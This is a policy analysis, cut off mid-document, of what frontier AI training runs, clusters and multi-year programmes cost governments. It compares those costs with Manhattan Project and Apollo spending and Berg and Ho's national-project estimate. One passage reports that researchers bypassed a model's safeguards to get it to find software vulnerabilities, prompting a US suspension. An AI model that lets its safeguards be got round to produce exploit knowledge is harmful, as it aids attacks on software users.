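# Can governments afford frontier AI training? Costs, budgets and national capacity

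## What a frontier training run is and why governments ask about paying for one

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable AI models of its time. It uses many thousands of specialised chips for months. Private companies pay for almost all such runs today. Since late 2024, official advisers and politicians in the United States, Europe and elsewhere have asked whether governments should pay for some of them, either to get ahead of a rival or to avoid depending on one. Whether governments could afford to is a narrower question that depends first on what the money would buy.

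### What happens during a run

A language model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, which are more or less random at the start of training. The model receives text in short pieces, called tokens, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training software compares that prediction with the text that actually follows and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. The predictions become good over trillions of tokens. Developers call this stage pre-training. In post-training, they train the model further on selected examples of good answers, then have it attempt problems many times and reinforce the attempts that succeed.

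The unit of this work is the FLOP, a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. By a common rule, which *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) applies to models of several sizes, a run takes roughly 6 × N × T FLOP, where N is the number of parameters in use and T is the number of tokens. The six comes from two calculations per parameter to make each prediction and about four more to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Learning by trial and error takes more calculations per token because the model must also generate the answers it learns from. In the paper's method, a second copy of the model also processes each answer, which brings the count to about ten calculations per parameter.

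Training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, according to Berg and Ho (2025) in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* The largest training run with a public estimate is that of Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The estimate is from Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI hardware and growth and supplies many of the field's basic numbers. The computation used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, last updated in November 2026.

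An ordinary computer is far too slow for this much arithmetic. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that a 2024 iPad would need several hundred thousand years to do the calculations used to train Grok 4. AI chips are processors that perform enormous numbers of simple calculations side by side. Nvidia's are the best known, and Google and Amazon design their own, but one company in Taiwan manufactures almost all of them, as Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which at its peak performs about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at a precision common in training. Real training runs fall well short of that peak. At 40 per cent of it, which Berg and Ho assume, one H100 would need about 40,000 years to repeat the Grok 4 computation, and 145,000 would need 100 days.

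Each of those chips handles part of the model or a share of the text, and they must constantly exchange results, which requires fast networking. A developer also needs buildings to house and cool the chips, and a large, steady supply of electricity. This whole arrangement is called a cluster, and its cost, much more than that of any single chip, makes frontier training a matter for national budgets.

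A government can use a smaller, less expensive cluster by training for longer, but only up to a point. GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, and Epoch AI found that the length of training runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year across 38 frontier language models released since 2020. Chips and training methods improve so quickly that a developer who begins a very long run can lose to one who waits, buys better hardware and starts later. Epoch AI puts the longest sensible run at about nine months, with a plausible range of six to fourteen, and expects frontier developers to reach that limit around 2027. Beyond that limit, a buyer who wants more computation has to buy more or better chips.

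### How large the machines are

The largest known AI data centre by computing capacity is Colossus 2, in Memphis, Tennessee. Epoch AI's trends page lists it at 1.5 million H100-equivalents, meaning its chips together match the peak speed of 1.5 million H100s. On the assumptions above, the whole site could repeat the Grok 4 computation in about ten days.

That covers more than a single training run. SpaceXAI owns the chips, but Anthropic and the coding company Cursor also use them, according to Epoch AI's page on the site, *Colossus 2*. Developers also use a great deal of computation for work other than the final training run, which produces the released model. Epoch AI estimated that most of the computation OpenAI devoted to research and development in 2024 went to experiments. A large data centre lets a company try many ideas at once. Lee (2025), in *Today’s largest data center can do more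 than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that a Microsoft site in Atlanta, then the largest data centre, could perform 23 training runs the size of GPT-4's every month.

Engineers usually describe these sites by how much power they use. A gigawatt is a billion watts, or 1,000 megawatts, roughly the rate at which a million American homes use power. The ranking changes by this measure because some chips do more work per watt than others. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts Amazon's New Carlisle site, which serves Anthropic, first at about 1,037 megawatts, with Colossus 2 at 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. The figures for the sites count only the computing equipment, and cooling and other losses can add 20 to 40 per cent at peak. Epoch AI estimates these figures from satellite images, permits and company statements,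 and expects about four in five to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

Data centre construction is fast by the standards of public works. Crews began clearing land for Colossus 2 in February 2025, and the site had about 239 megawatts of computing equipment that October and 946 by June 2026. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt site typically takes about two years to build. It also finds that the size of the largest single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that pace held, a state that approved a data centre as large as the current record holder and opened it two years later would own one about a tenth the size of the largest site at that time.

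### Who pays now

Five large firms, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, held about 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They pay for it with profits from their older businesses and with borrowed money. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of the computing power they use, and pay for it with customers' fees and investors' money. Those investors have very high expectations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reported that a funding round in May 2026 valued Anthropic at $965 billion, and that the company had since filed papers to sell shares to the public. SpaceXAI both trains its own models and rents out capacity to competitors.

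Governments used to play a larger part in AI computing. American public laboratories ran several of the leading early machines, but the private share of the world's AI computing capacity rose from 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI Supercomputers*. Public capacity grew 1.8-fold a year, while private capacity grew 2.7-fold. In May 2025 the largest known public AI machine, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had less than a quarter of the performance of xAI's first Colossus.

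There is also little sign that private money will soon run out. An August 2026 case study of Anthropic, listed among Epoch AI's *AI data centers* publications, concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to further growth. For now, then, the case for public payment rests on who controls the result, not on a shortage of investors. Two events brought the question of control to governments' attention.

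### The 2024 proposal for a national AGI programme

In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises the US Congress, recommended that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). This was the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. The commission defined AGI as systems that are at least as good as humans in every cognitive domain and would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. All twelve members voted to approve the report, but its recommendations do not bind Congress.

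The plan was less like the wartime bomb project than its name suggests. The commission asked Congress to authorise and fund multiyear executive-branch contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, rather than a government laboratory. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, the highest priority for American defence orders, which obliges suppliers to fill those orders before others. Public money would thus have gone largely to the firms that already build frontier models. The commission did not say how much money it wanted, and Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* pointed out the lack of a funding plan.

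Berg and Ho later estimated that the United States could carry out a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP by the end of 2027 through an "AI Manhattan Project", about 400 times the size of Grok 4's run. They defined this as a project that the US government starts, that pools private computing resources, and that spends a share of national income similar to that of the Manhattan Project or the Apollo programme at its peak. They assumed ample investment and political support at the outset, so their estimate reflects what chips and power stations would allow and gives little indication of whether a legislature would approve the money or keep approving it.

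### The suspension of June 2026

The commission's argument was about winning a race, but events in June 2026 gave other countries a more defensive reason to consider paying for a training run. On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of its newest model, Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners working on cyber defence. On 12 June the US government directed the company to suspend access for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the country, including its own employees. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. Fortune (2026) reported that the directive used the Commerce Department's export controls, which restrict what may leave the United States or reach foreigners.

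Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the cause was that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and general access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

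The interruption lasted less than three weeks. According to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026), the research firm Gartner called it the first time a government had blocked an AI model that customers were already using. Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, concluded from it that "it is never a good idea to have one option." *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) describes similar alarm in Britain, France, Finland and Germany, and *US embargo reignites global sovereign AI push after Anthropic models shut down* (Whitford, Patel and Newman, 2026) describes the same debate in India. Later that month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small set of approved customers after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

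The most direct argument for building came from the French AI and Digital Council, a government advisory body. Its *Dependence Day?* (2026) described the suspension as a "kill switch" made real, and argued that data centres on French soil would not protect French users if the service running in them remained American. The council concluded that France and Europe needed their own frontier research, with publicly financed computing power set aside for it. Its note describes the measure as a suspension for non-US users, but Anthropic cut off everyone. The order itself did concern foreigners, however, and American organisations were the first to get Mythos 5 back.

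It is much less clear whether this justifies the price of a frontier model. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe might do better with smaller, more efficient models, and asked whether closing a gap of a few percentage points was worth an all-out race. *Middle power AI agency* (2026), from the American think tank Brookings, takes the directive as proof that access can disappear, but argues that no middle power can match the United States or China across the whole chain from chips to applications. It also notes that for very little money, countries can get Chinese models that are close to the frontier and whose parameters are free to download. A government that fears being cut off may be content with a model some months behind the best, but trying to win, as the American commission wanted to, requires a leading model and will cost far more.

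### The question in exact form

Whether a government can afford frontier training depends on what it is paying for, what counts as public money, and whether other governments share the cost. It could rent machines for one final training run, buy a cluster, or cover the programme cost, which is everything a developer needs to stay at the frontier for several years. Public money here means taxes and state borrowing, not the private investment that ministers hope to attract and often include in the headline figure. Several governments together may be able to afford what one cannot.

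Training computation is growing fivefold a year, so a state that pays for one training run gets a model that is at the frontier when it is finished but well behind soon afterwards. The question for any state is therefore whether it could pay for frontier training with public money and without partners, and for how many years.

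## The price of a run, of a cluster and of a whole programme

*The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the hardware used to train OpenAI's GPT-4 cost about $40 million to use for a few months and about $800 million to buy. Neither figure includes the years of experiments and replacement hardware a developer needs to stay at the frontier. A government that approved $40 million and then had to buy the machines would need about twenty times as much.

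### The final run

Published figures for the "cost of training" a model are often amortised costs of the final run. The developer still has its chips afterwards, so the calculation charges the run only for the share of their working life that it used up, plus the electricity:

*amortised cost = hardware price × (length of run ÷ working life of hardware) + energy*

Chips lose value mainly because newer ones do more for the same money, and breakdowns matter much less. Cottier and colleagues therefore replaced the fixed working life with a rate of depreciation based on how fast chips were improving. In their model, hardware loses about 28 per cent of its value a year. If GPT-4's chips had been on sale for two years when training began, hardware that cost $800 million would by then have been worth about $420 million. A 95-day run would use up about 8 per cent of that, or $35 million, and electricity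 would bring the total close to the published $40 million.

The researchers applied the method to 41 models released between late 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training computation when it came out. They found that the amortised cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a plausible range of 2.0 to 2.9. As a check, they also priced the runs at cloud rental prices for the chips. These estimates were about twice as high on average but grew at nearly the same rate, 2.5-fold a year. Extending the trend from GPT-4, they forecast that the most expensive publicly announced model would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

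Epoch AI now estimates that training costs grow faster than that, at 3.5-fold a year, which doubles them in less than seven months. This fits the growth in training computation, which increases fivefold a year. A dollar spent on AI chips buys about 1.49 times as much performance as it did a year before, so costs should grow only about 3.4-fold. Some of the gap from the older estimate may come from the choice of models and hardware, because Cottier and colleagues' own rate rises to about threefold when they leave out Google's in-house chips, whose cost they had to estimate.

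Developers seldom disclose what a run cost, so a figure for 2026 has to be extrapolated. Applied to GPT-4's $40 million in March 2023, the older growth rate gives about $1.1 billion by December 2026 and the newer one about $4.4 billion. Grok 4, from 2025, is a later starting point. On the earlier assumption that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak, its training would take about 350 million H100 chip-hours. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour for similar chips. At that price, Grok 4's computation would cost roughly $0.5 billion to $1 billion. After one more year of 3.5-fold growth, a record run in mid-2026 would cost between $1.8 billion and $3.7 billion.

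A reasonable projection for the largest runs of 2026 is therefore $1 billion to $4 billion. Many models probably cost less, since most releases do not use a record amount of computation.

Industry forecasts have been higher than these estimates. Cottier and colleagues noted that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected developers to spend close to $1 billion on a single run in 2024. Denain and Wu estimated that OpenAI spent only about $500 million in 2024 on the final runs of all its released models, including GPT-4.5. The first billion-dollar run probably came a year or two later than Amodei expected, about when the historical trend implied.

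### The cluster

A developer training on its own machines has to buy all of them before the run begins. Cottier and colleagues found that the purchase price of the hardware was usually ten to a hundred times the amortised cost, and that the purchase price had grown about 2.5-fold a year. These prices include servers and the networking between them, but not land, buildings or power supply.

Epoch AI's guide to AI data centres puts the cost of the whole of OpenAI's one-gigawatt complex in Abilene, Texas, at about $32 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* gives a newer estimate, from May 2026, of $38 billion in capital expenditure before a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre opens and $0.9 billion a year to run it. Four years of operation would therefore add less than a tenth to the upfront cost. Electricity is a small part of the total cost, although supplying it is a serious problem for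 whoever has to do so.

The gap between the price of a run and the price of a cluster has persisted through several generations of models. Belfield (2024), a researcher at Cambridge, compared the two in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* while arguing that the United States and its allies should share the expense. Belfield labelled each step in scale with the name of an OpenAI model. The first three rows of the table describe models that already existed, and the rest are predictions made in September 2024. All prices are given as orders of magnitude in 2023 dollars.

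| Step | Final run | Cluster | Computation and date of the run | Size of the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | $10,000–100,000 | $100,000–1 million | 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP, 2019 | hundreds of H100s or fewer |
| GPT-3 | $1–10 million | $10–100 million | 3 × 10²³ FLOP, 2020 | up to 1,000 H100s, 1 MW |
| GPT-4 | $10–100 million | $100 million–1 billion | 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 2022 | 10,000 H100s, 10 MW |
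| GPT-5 | $100 million–1 billion | $1–10 billion | 10²⁶–10²⁷ FLOP, 2025? | 100,000 H100s, 100 MW |
| GPT-6 | $1–10 billion | $10–100 billion | 10²⁷–10²⁸ FLOP, 2028? | 1 million H100s, 1 GW |
| GPT-7 | $10–100 billion | $100 billion–1 trillion | 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2030? | 10–30 million H100s, 3–8 GW |
| GPT-8 | $100 billion–1 trillion | over $1 trillion | 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, after 2030 | 100 million H100s, 100 GW |

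Belfield's near-term predictions have been fairly accurate. Grok 4's training run matches the GPT-5 row in computation, price and date, with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025 at a rental cost of up to about $1 billion. The cluster in the GPT-6 row closely resembles Colossus 2, with its 1.5 million H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts. If anything, the predicted pace was too slow. The table puts a run on such a cluster in 2028, but Colossus 2 had reached that size by mid-2026 and could perform 10²⁷ FLOP in about three weeks.

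*How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* (2024), the summary that Cottier and colleagues published with their paper, erred in the same direction. It extended past growth in power use to project the first gigawatt-scale AI supercomputers in 2029, but Amazon's New Carlisle site passed a gigawatt about three years before that.

The $100 billion cluster is harder to judge. Belfield based that step on 2024 press reports about Stargate, a planned machine that would cost $100 billion and hold the equivalent of 10 to 30 million H100s. *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, described a trillion-dollar cluster that would use a fifth of American electricity production.

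No single site has yet come near $100 billion. OpenAI and its partners later gave the Stargate name to a group of separate sites, including Abilene. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes the largest developers as planning deployments that cost tens to hundreds of billions of dollars, and Meta's Hyperion data centre may come close to $100 billion on its own. Epoch AI expects Hyperion to have the capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. If it needs as much power per unit of computing as Colossus 2 and costs $38 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $90 billion. This is only a rough guide to scale, because newer chips would change both assumptions.

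The 2024 reports overestimated what the money would buy. By the same arithmetic, $100 billion would pay for about 2.6 gigawatts and a little over 4 million H100-equivalents at 2026 prices, less than half of the lowest figure reported for Stargate. The largest sites today have about a hundredth of the 100 gigawatts listed for the trillion-dollar cluster in Belfield's last row.

### The programme

The prices given so far exclude the cost of working out what to train. To do this, a developer has to test ideas on small models, generate training data and train some models that it never releases.

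Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with everything companies spent on research computation. For OpenAI, they used Epoch AI's earlier estimate for 2024. For two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, they took total spending on research computation from documents the companies published when they sold shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. They then estimated the cost of the final runs by dividing the number of calculations used to train each released model by the likely speed of the chips and multiplying by a rental price. Because companies pay for research before the resulting model comes out, Denain and Wu matched each period of spending with the models released one quarter later.

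Final training runs accounted for 9.6 per cent of research compute spending at OpenAI, 12.3 per cent at Z.ai and 22.6 per cent at MiniMax. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, while Z.ai spent $216 million and MiniMax $141 million over comparable twelve-month periods. These shares are highly uncertain, especially MiniMax's, because a single video model of uncertain size makes up about 40 per cent of its estimated training total. Excluding that model's family, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 per cent.

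These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the computation, because chips often sit idle between experiments but rarely during a final run. A finance ministry has to budget for the spending, and the total was between four and ten times the cost of the final runs. In 2024, Cottier and colleagues used a much lower multiple, assuming that all the computation behind a model came to between 1.2 and 4 times that of its final run. However, they were estimating the development of one model, while Denain and Wu counted a company's entire research effort. That effort includes work that led to no product, which a state also has to pay for if it wants to stay at the frontier.

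A state might pay less if it is content to follow the leading developers. They have to try many ideas, and a follower can learn which ones worked by studying their publications or their models' answers. MiniMax's higher share fits this explanation. Anthropic has accused the company of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for use in training. But Z.ai is also behind the frontier, and its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu have data on only three companies and treat the question as open, so a government would be unwise to assume in its budget that following costs less.

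Staff are the other large cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated that research staff, including their company shares, made up 29 to 49 per cent of the full development cost of each of GPT-3, GPT-4, Google's Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B, while energy made up only 2 to 6 per cent. A ministry has no fast-rising shares to offer, so it would have to pay in cash or accept that some people will go elsewhere.

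According to *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Sacra, a firm that researches private companies, puts the quarterly figure at $9.863 billion. This spending has grown about fourfold a year at Anthropic and about threefold a year at OpenAI.

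That bill also covers the computers that answer customers' requests. Using press reports, Epoch AI divides Anthropic's 2025 compute spending into $4.1 billion for training and research and $2.7 billion for serving customers. If training and research still took 60 per cent, the company would now be spending about $24 billion a year on them. Their share has probably fallen, since quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in a year and compute spending grew much less. At 40 per cent, they would cost about $16 billion a year.

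If a tenth of that went to final runs, as at OpenAI, they would cost about $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion a year, reasonably close to the estimate for a record run in 2026. A government that wanted to match Anthropic's research, and had no customers to serve, might therefore need $15 billion to $25 billion a year for computing, before salaries. It would also have no revenue comparable to the $17 billion that customers paid Anthropic in the same quarter.

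Staying at the frontier also means committing money years in advance. Anthropic has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all of them for compute and infrastructure, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. The total is close to the cost of Aschenbrenner's trillion-dollar cluster, but it is spread over about two decades and also covers serving customers.

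### A worked example

Suppose a government buys a $100 billion cluster, expects it to last four years and uses all of it for a 100-day run. Four years are 1,460 days, so the run takes up 100/1,460 of the cluster's life:

*$100 billion × 100 ÷ 1,460 ≈ $6.8 billion*

Running a 2.6-gigawatt site for the 100 days would add about $0.65 billion at Epoch AI's rate of $0.9 billion per gigawatt a year, bringing the cost of the run to roughly $7.5 billion. The depreciation assumption has a larger effect. The charge for the 100 days is $6.8 billion with a four-year life, but about $8.8 billion with Cottier and colleagues' rate of depreciation, because new hardware then loses value faster at the start.

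At 40 per cent of peak speed, the cluster could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 100 days, nearly 30 times the computation used to train Grok 4. If the current trend continues, frontier developers will reach training runs of that size in the second half of 2027.

The government still has to pay the whole $100 billion, because nobody sells a fifteenth of a cluster's life at cost price. After the run, it owns a cluster with more than 90 per cent of its working life left, which loses about $68 million in value every day whether anyone uses it or not. Experiments would fill much of that time. If final runs took up 9.6 per cent of the cluster's four years, the same as their share of OpenAI's research spending, they would use about 140 days and leave the other 1,320 for the research that makes them worth doing. The $6.8 billion is therefore a fair price for the run only if the government has a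 research programme, paying customers or tenants to use the cluster the rest of the time; otherwise, the run has in effect cost $100 billion.

### What a treasury pays if it rents, and if it builds

A government that rents a cluster pays only for the hours it uses, at a price that includes the owner's electricity, buildings and profit. Cottier and colleagues' comparison suggests that renting costs about twice the amortised cost of owning, so the 100-day run in the example would cost around $14 billion. That is far less than the $100 billion needed to buy the cluster, but the government owns nothing when the run ends.

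A government that wanted a frontier cluster for only a hundred days might have to pay still more, because it would be buying compute on a short-term contract. Anthropic bought $5 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half of its compute bill. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reported that this capacity cost significantly more than capacity under the company's multi-year contracts, and was the main reason for a quarterly operating loss.

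Longer contracts are cheaper per hour but commit the buyer to much larger sums. According to the investment firm inter.capital, Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at the two Colossus sites. A hundred days under that contract cost about $4.1 billion, and the full term up to $45 billion. Either side can leave with 90 days' notice, which is less time than the run in the example would take. Such a contract would do little for a state worried about losing access to foreign models, because the provider could end it before the state's own model was finished.

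Anthropic has relied on renting computing capacity. Forlini (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that the company intends to set up its own data centres, which it expects to replace its short-term capacity at lower cost.

A government that wants its own cluster has to budget for the full purchase price, although the amortised cost is useful for comparing one model with another. At current prices, a gigawatt of capacity costs $38 billion and the cluster in the example costs $100 billion, with most of the money due before the first run starts. If the $100 billion cluster took two years to build, like a typical gigawatt site, the government would need about $50 billion a year during construction, and then more than $2 billion a year to operate it.

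## Manhattan Project and Apollo spending as a measure

The Manhattan Project and the Apollo Moon landings help to show what a determined government can pay. In its most expensive year, the Manhattan Project took a share of the US economy that would be worth $122 billion today. Berg and Ho based the budget of their "AI Manhattan Project" on that share and the equivalent for Apollo. A $100 billion cluster would need $50 billion a year during construction, less than half of the $122 billion. But there are several ways to convert the projects' costs into today's money, and the estimates for the Manhattan Project range from $36 billion for the whole project to $122 billion for that single year.

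### What the two projects cost

The US government spent about $1.89 billion on the Manhattan Project from 1942 to the end of 1945, according to Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*. The Congressional Research Service's 2009 report *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* puts the cost at $2.2 billion for 1942 through 1946. The original estimate, for 1942 to 1944, was about $148 million.

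In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) calculated that about 80 per cent of the project's spending went on the plants that produced uranium and plutonium for the bombs, and only 4 per cent on Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed them. Similarly, in a frontier AI budget, chips and buildings cost far more than the final run that produces the model.

The Manhattan Project took 0.4 per cent of GDP and 1 per cent of federal spending in its peak year, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Service dates the peak to 1946, but Brookings's date of 1944 is much more likely, because only about $0.3 billion of the project's total cost came after 1945. The Service's percentages also imply that federal spending was about 40 per cent of GDP in the peak year, which fits the height of the war. Defence alone took more than 40 per cent of GDP in 1943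 and 1944, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020).

Apollo cost roughly ten times as much as the Manhattan Project, before adjusting for inflation, but historians disagree about what to include. The Congressional Research Service gives $19.4 billion for 1960 to 1973. The Planetary Society, a nonprofit that promotes space exploration, gives $25.8 billion in *How much did the Apollo program cost?*, including $5.2 billion for ground facilities, salaries and overhead. Its total rises to $28 billion with the Gemini flights and robotic Moon probes that prepared for Apollo. NASA's own accountants had the same trouble. In the agency's archive, Casey Dreier (2019), in *Reconstructing the Cost of the One Giant Leap*, found notes from a meeting meant to settle on one figure, which described the data as "extremely sketchy".

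Apollo spending peaked at $3 billion in 1966, three years before the first landing. The Congressional Research Service puts this at 0.4 per cent of GDP and 2.2 per cent of federal spending. The share of GDP was about the same as the Manhattan Project's at its peak. Berg and Ho's figure of about 0.8 per cent of GDP and the figure of roughly 4.4 per cent of the federal budget in CBS News' *Apollo 11* both cover all of NASA.

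### Which measure to use

| Measure | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Total in the money of the time | $1.9–2.2 billion | $19.4–25.8 billion |
| Total adjusted for inflation | about $36 billion | about $309 billion |
| Peak-year share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: about 0.8%) |
| Peak-year share of federal spending | 1.0% | 2.2% (all of NASA: about 4.4%) |
| Same share of GDP in 2025, for one year | $122 billion | $122 billion (all of NASA: $244 billion) |

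The $36 billion figure comes from a Reuters analysis reported in TechRadar's *The AI boom is now consuming more money than Apollo* (2026). An inflation-adjusted total estimates the cost of buying the same labour and materials again, and depends heavily on the price index used. Brookings multiplied the original spending by about 11 to convert it to 1996 prices, while the Congressional Research Service multiplied it by only 10 to convert it to 2008 prices, although prices had risen in between. Wellerstein used an index of production workers' pay, because most of the work was construction, and got $30 billion in 2012 dollars.

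The peak-year share is more useful for judging whether a country can afford something, because it shows how much of its output the country gave up in the hardest year. The American economy has grown much faster than prices since the 1940s, so the same factories would now take a much smaller share of its output. Adjusting for prices and adjusting for the size of the economy also give very different figures for Apollo. In a spreadsheet for the Planetary Society, Dreier converted the $28 billion lunar effort to $326 billion in 2024 prices, but to $717 billion as an equal share of the 2020 economy.

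The share of federal spending is a better measure of how hard the money was to find than the share of GDP, because a government spends only part of GDP. The Manhattan Project and Apollo took equal shares of GDP in their peak years, but Apollo took more than twice as large a share of the federal budget, because the war had enlarged the budget in the 1940s. Apollo would therefore have been harder to fund by cutting other programmes or raising taxes.

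Mixing up these measures can produce large errors. *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, by the investor Tomasz Tunguz, compares peak single-year spending on several projects and lists the Manhattan Project at $36 billion, or 0.9 per cent of GDP, in 1945. But $36 billion is the cost of the whole project, and dividing several years' spending by one year's GDP more than doubles the share.

### Berg and Ho's calculation

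In July 2025, Berg and Ho asked how much training computation the United States could buy with NASA's peak share of the economy, $244 billion a year, for three years. Their sum is:

*0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × $244 billion × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second per dollar × 100 days × 86,400 seconds per day × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP*

Multiplying by 0.8 sets aside a fifth of the money for costs other than hardware, which leaves about $195 billion a year. At 2.2 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per second for each dollar, an H100 costs about $45,000, so the first year's money buys 4.3 million of them. Berg and Ho assumed that a dollar would buy 1.3 times as much performance each year as the year before. The second year's money therefore buys the equivalent of 5.6 million H100s and the third year's buys 7.3 million, for a total of about 17 million.

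All the chips then run a single training job for 100 days at 40 per cent of their peak speed. The final factor of 2 comes from storing numbers in 8 bits instead of 16, which doubles the chips' calculation speed. The result is about 240 times the computation used to train Grok 4. The computation scales in proportion to the budget, so a project with Apollo's own 0.4 per cent share would get half as much, about 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

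Three years at $244 billion a year would cost $732 billion, more than twice the inflation-adjusted cost of all of Apollo. NASA's spending in the 1960s is a precedent for keeping up such a pace that long. From 1965 to 1967 it averaged 92 per cent of its 1966 peak, according to OpenTheBooks' *National Aeronautics and Space Administration*.

Berg and Ho also made an estimate based on private spending rather than a public budget, in which the government would pool the chips that American companies were buying anyway. From Nvidia's revenue and the American share of world AI computing, they estimated that the country already had about $99 billion worth of suitable hardware, and projected further purchases of about $230 billion a year. Together these would amount to about 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

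They estimate that a 100-day run on those chips would use 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which seems high. At the speed and utilisation in their first calculation, 27 million H100s would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁹ FLOP, which is closer to their headline result of 2 × 10²⁹. Either way, the two estimates are of the same order of magnitude, because private companies were already on course to spend about as much each year as NASA's peak share would provide. Berg and Ho thought that pooling alone would bring forward the growth of training runs by about a year, but they did not estimate its cost. A government would have to rent or requisition chips that the companies were using to serve customers.

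Berg and Ho estimated that the same 27 million chips would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average, and thought the government could secure that much power. Power companies were already planning 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity for 2027, and 7.4 gigawatts of it would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. An earlier Epoch AI study found that power plants of more than 3 gigawatts usually take about five years to build, but Berg and Ho expected emergency powers to shorten this.

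The estimate of 7.4 gigawatts is probably much too low. Berg and Ho multiplied the chips' power use by 0.4, the same factor they applied to the chips' speed. But a chip performing 40 per cent of its peak calculations uses more than 40 per cent of its peak power, because it also uses energy moving data and waiting for other chips. Without that factor, the estimate rises to 18.5 gigawatts. Data from Colossus 2 support the higher figure. At its ratio of chips to power, 27 million H100-equivalents would need about 17 gigawatts for the computing equipment alone. More efficient chips would need less, but the planned gas plants would probably still fall well short.

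Berg and Ho had other doubts about their estimate. A government might start such a project only in a crisis, such as a war over Taiwan, which could cut off the supply of chips. The government's orders could also drive up the price of chips. And developers normally scale up their training runs in stages, with experiments and trial runs at each stage to find problems. Berg and Ho suggested that this was partly why GPT-4.5 took longer to train than expected. Money cannot remove all of that delay, so developers given 17 million chips might not know how to use them right away.

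The target of a training run by the end of 2027 has also slipped, because it required the first $244 billion in 2025 and Congress approved nothing on that scale. If training computation keeps growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's level, private developers will reach 1.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP around the end of 2028 without a national project.

### Private spending has passed both peaks

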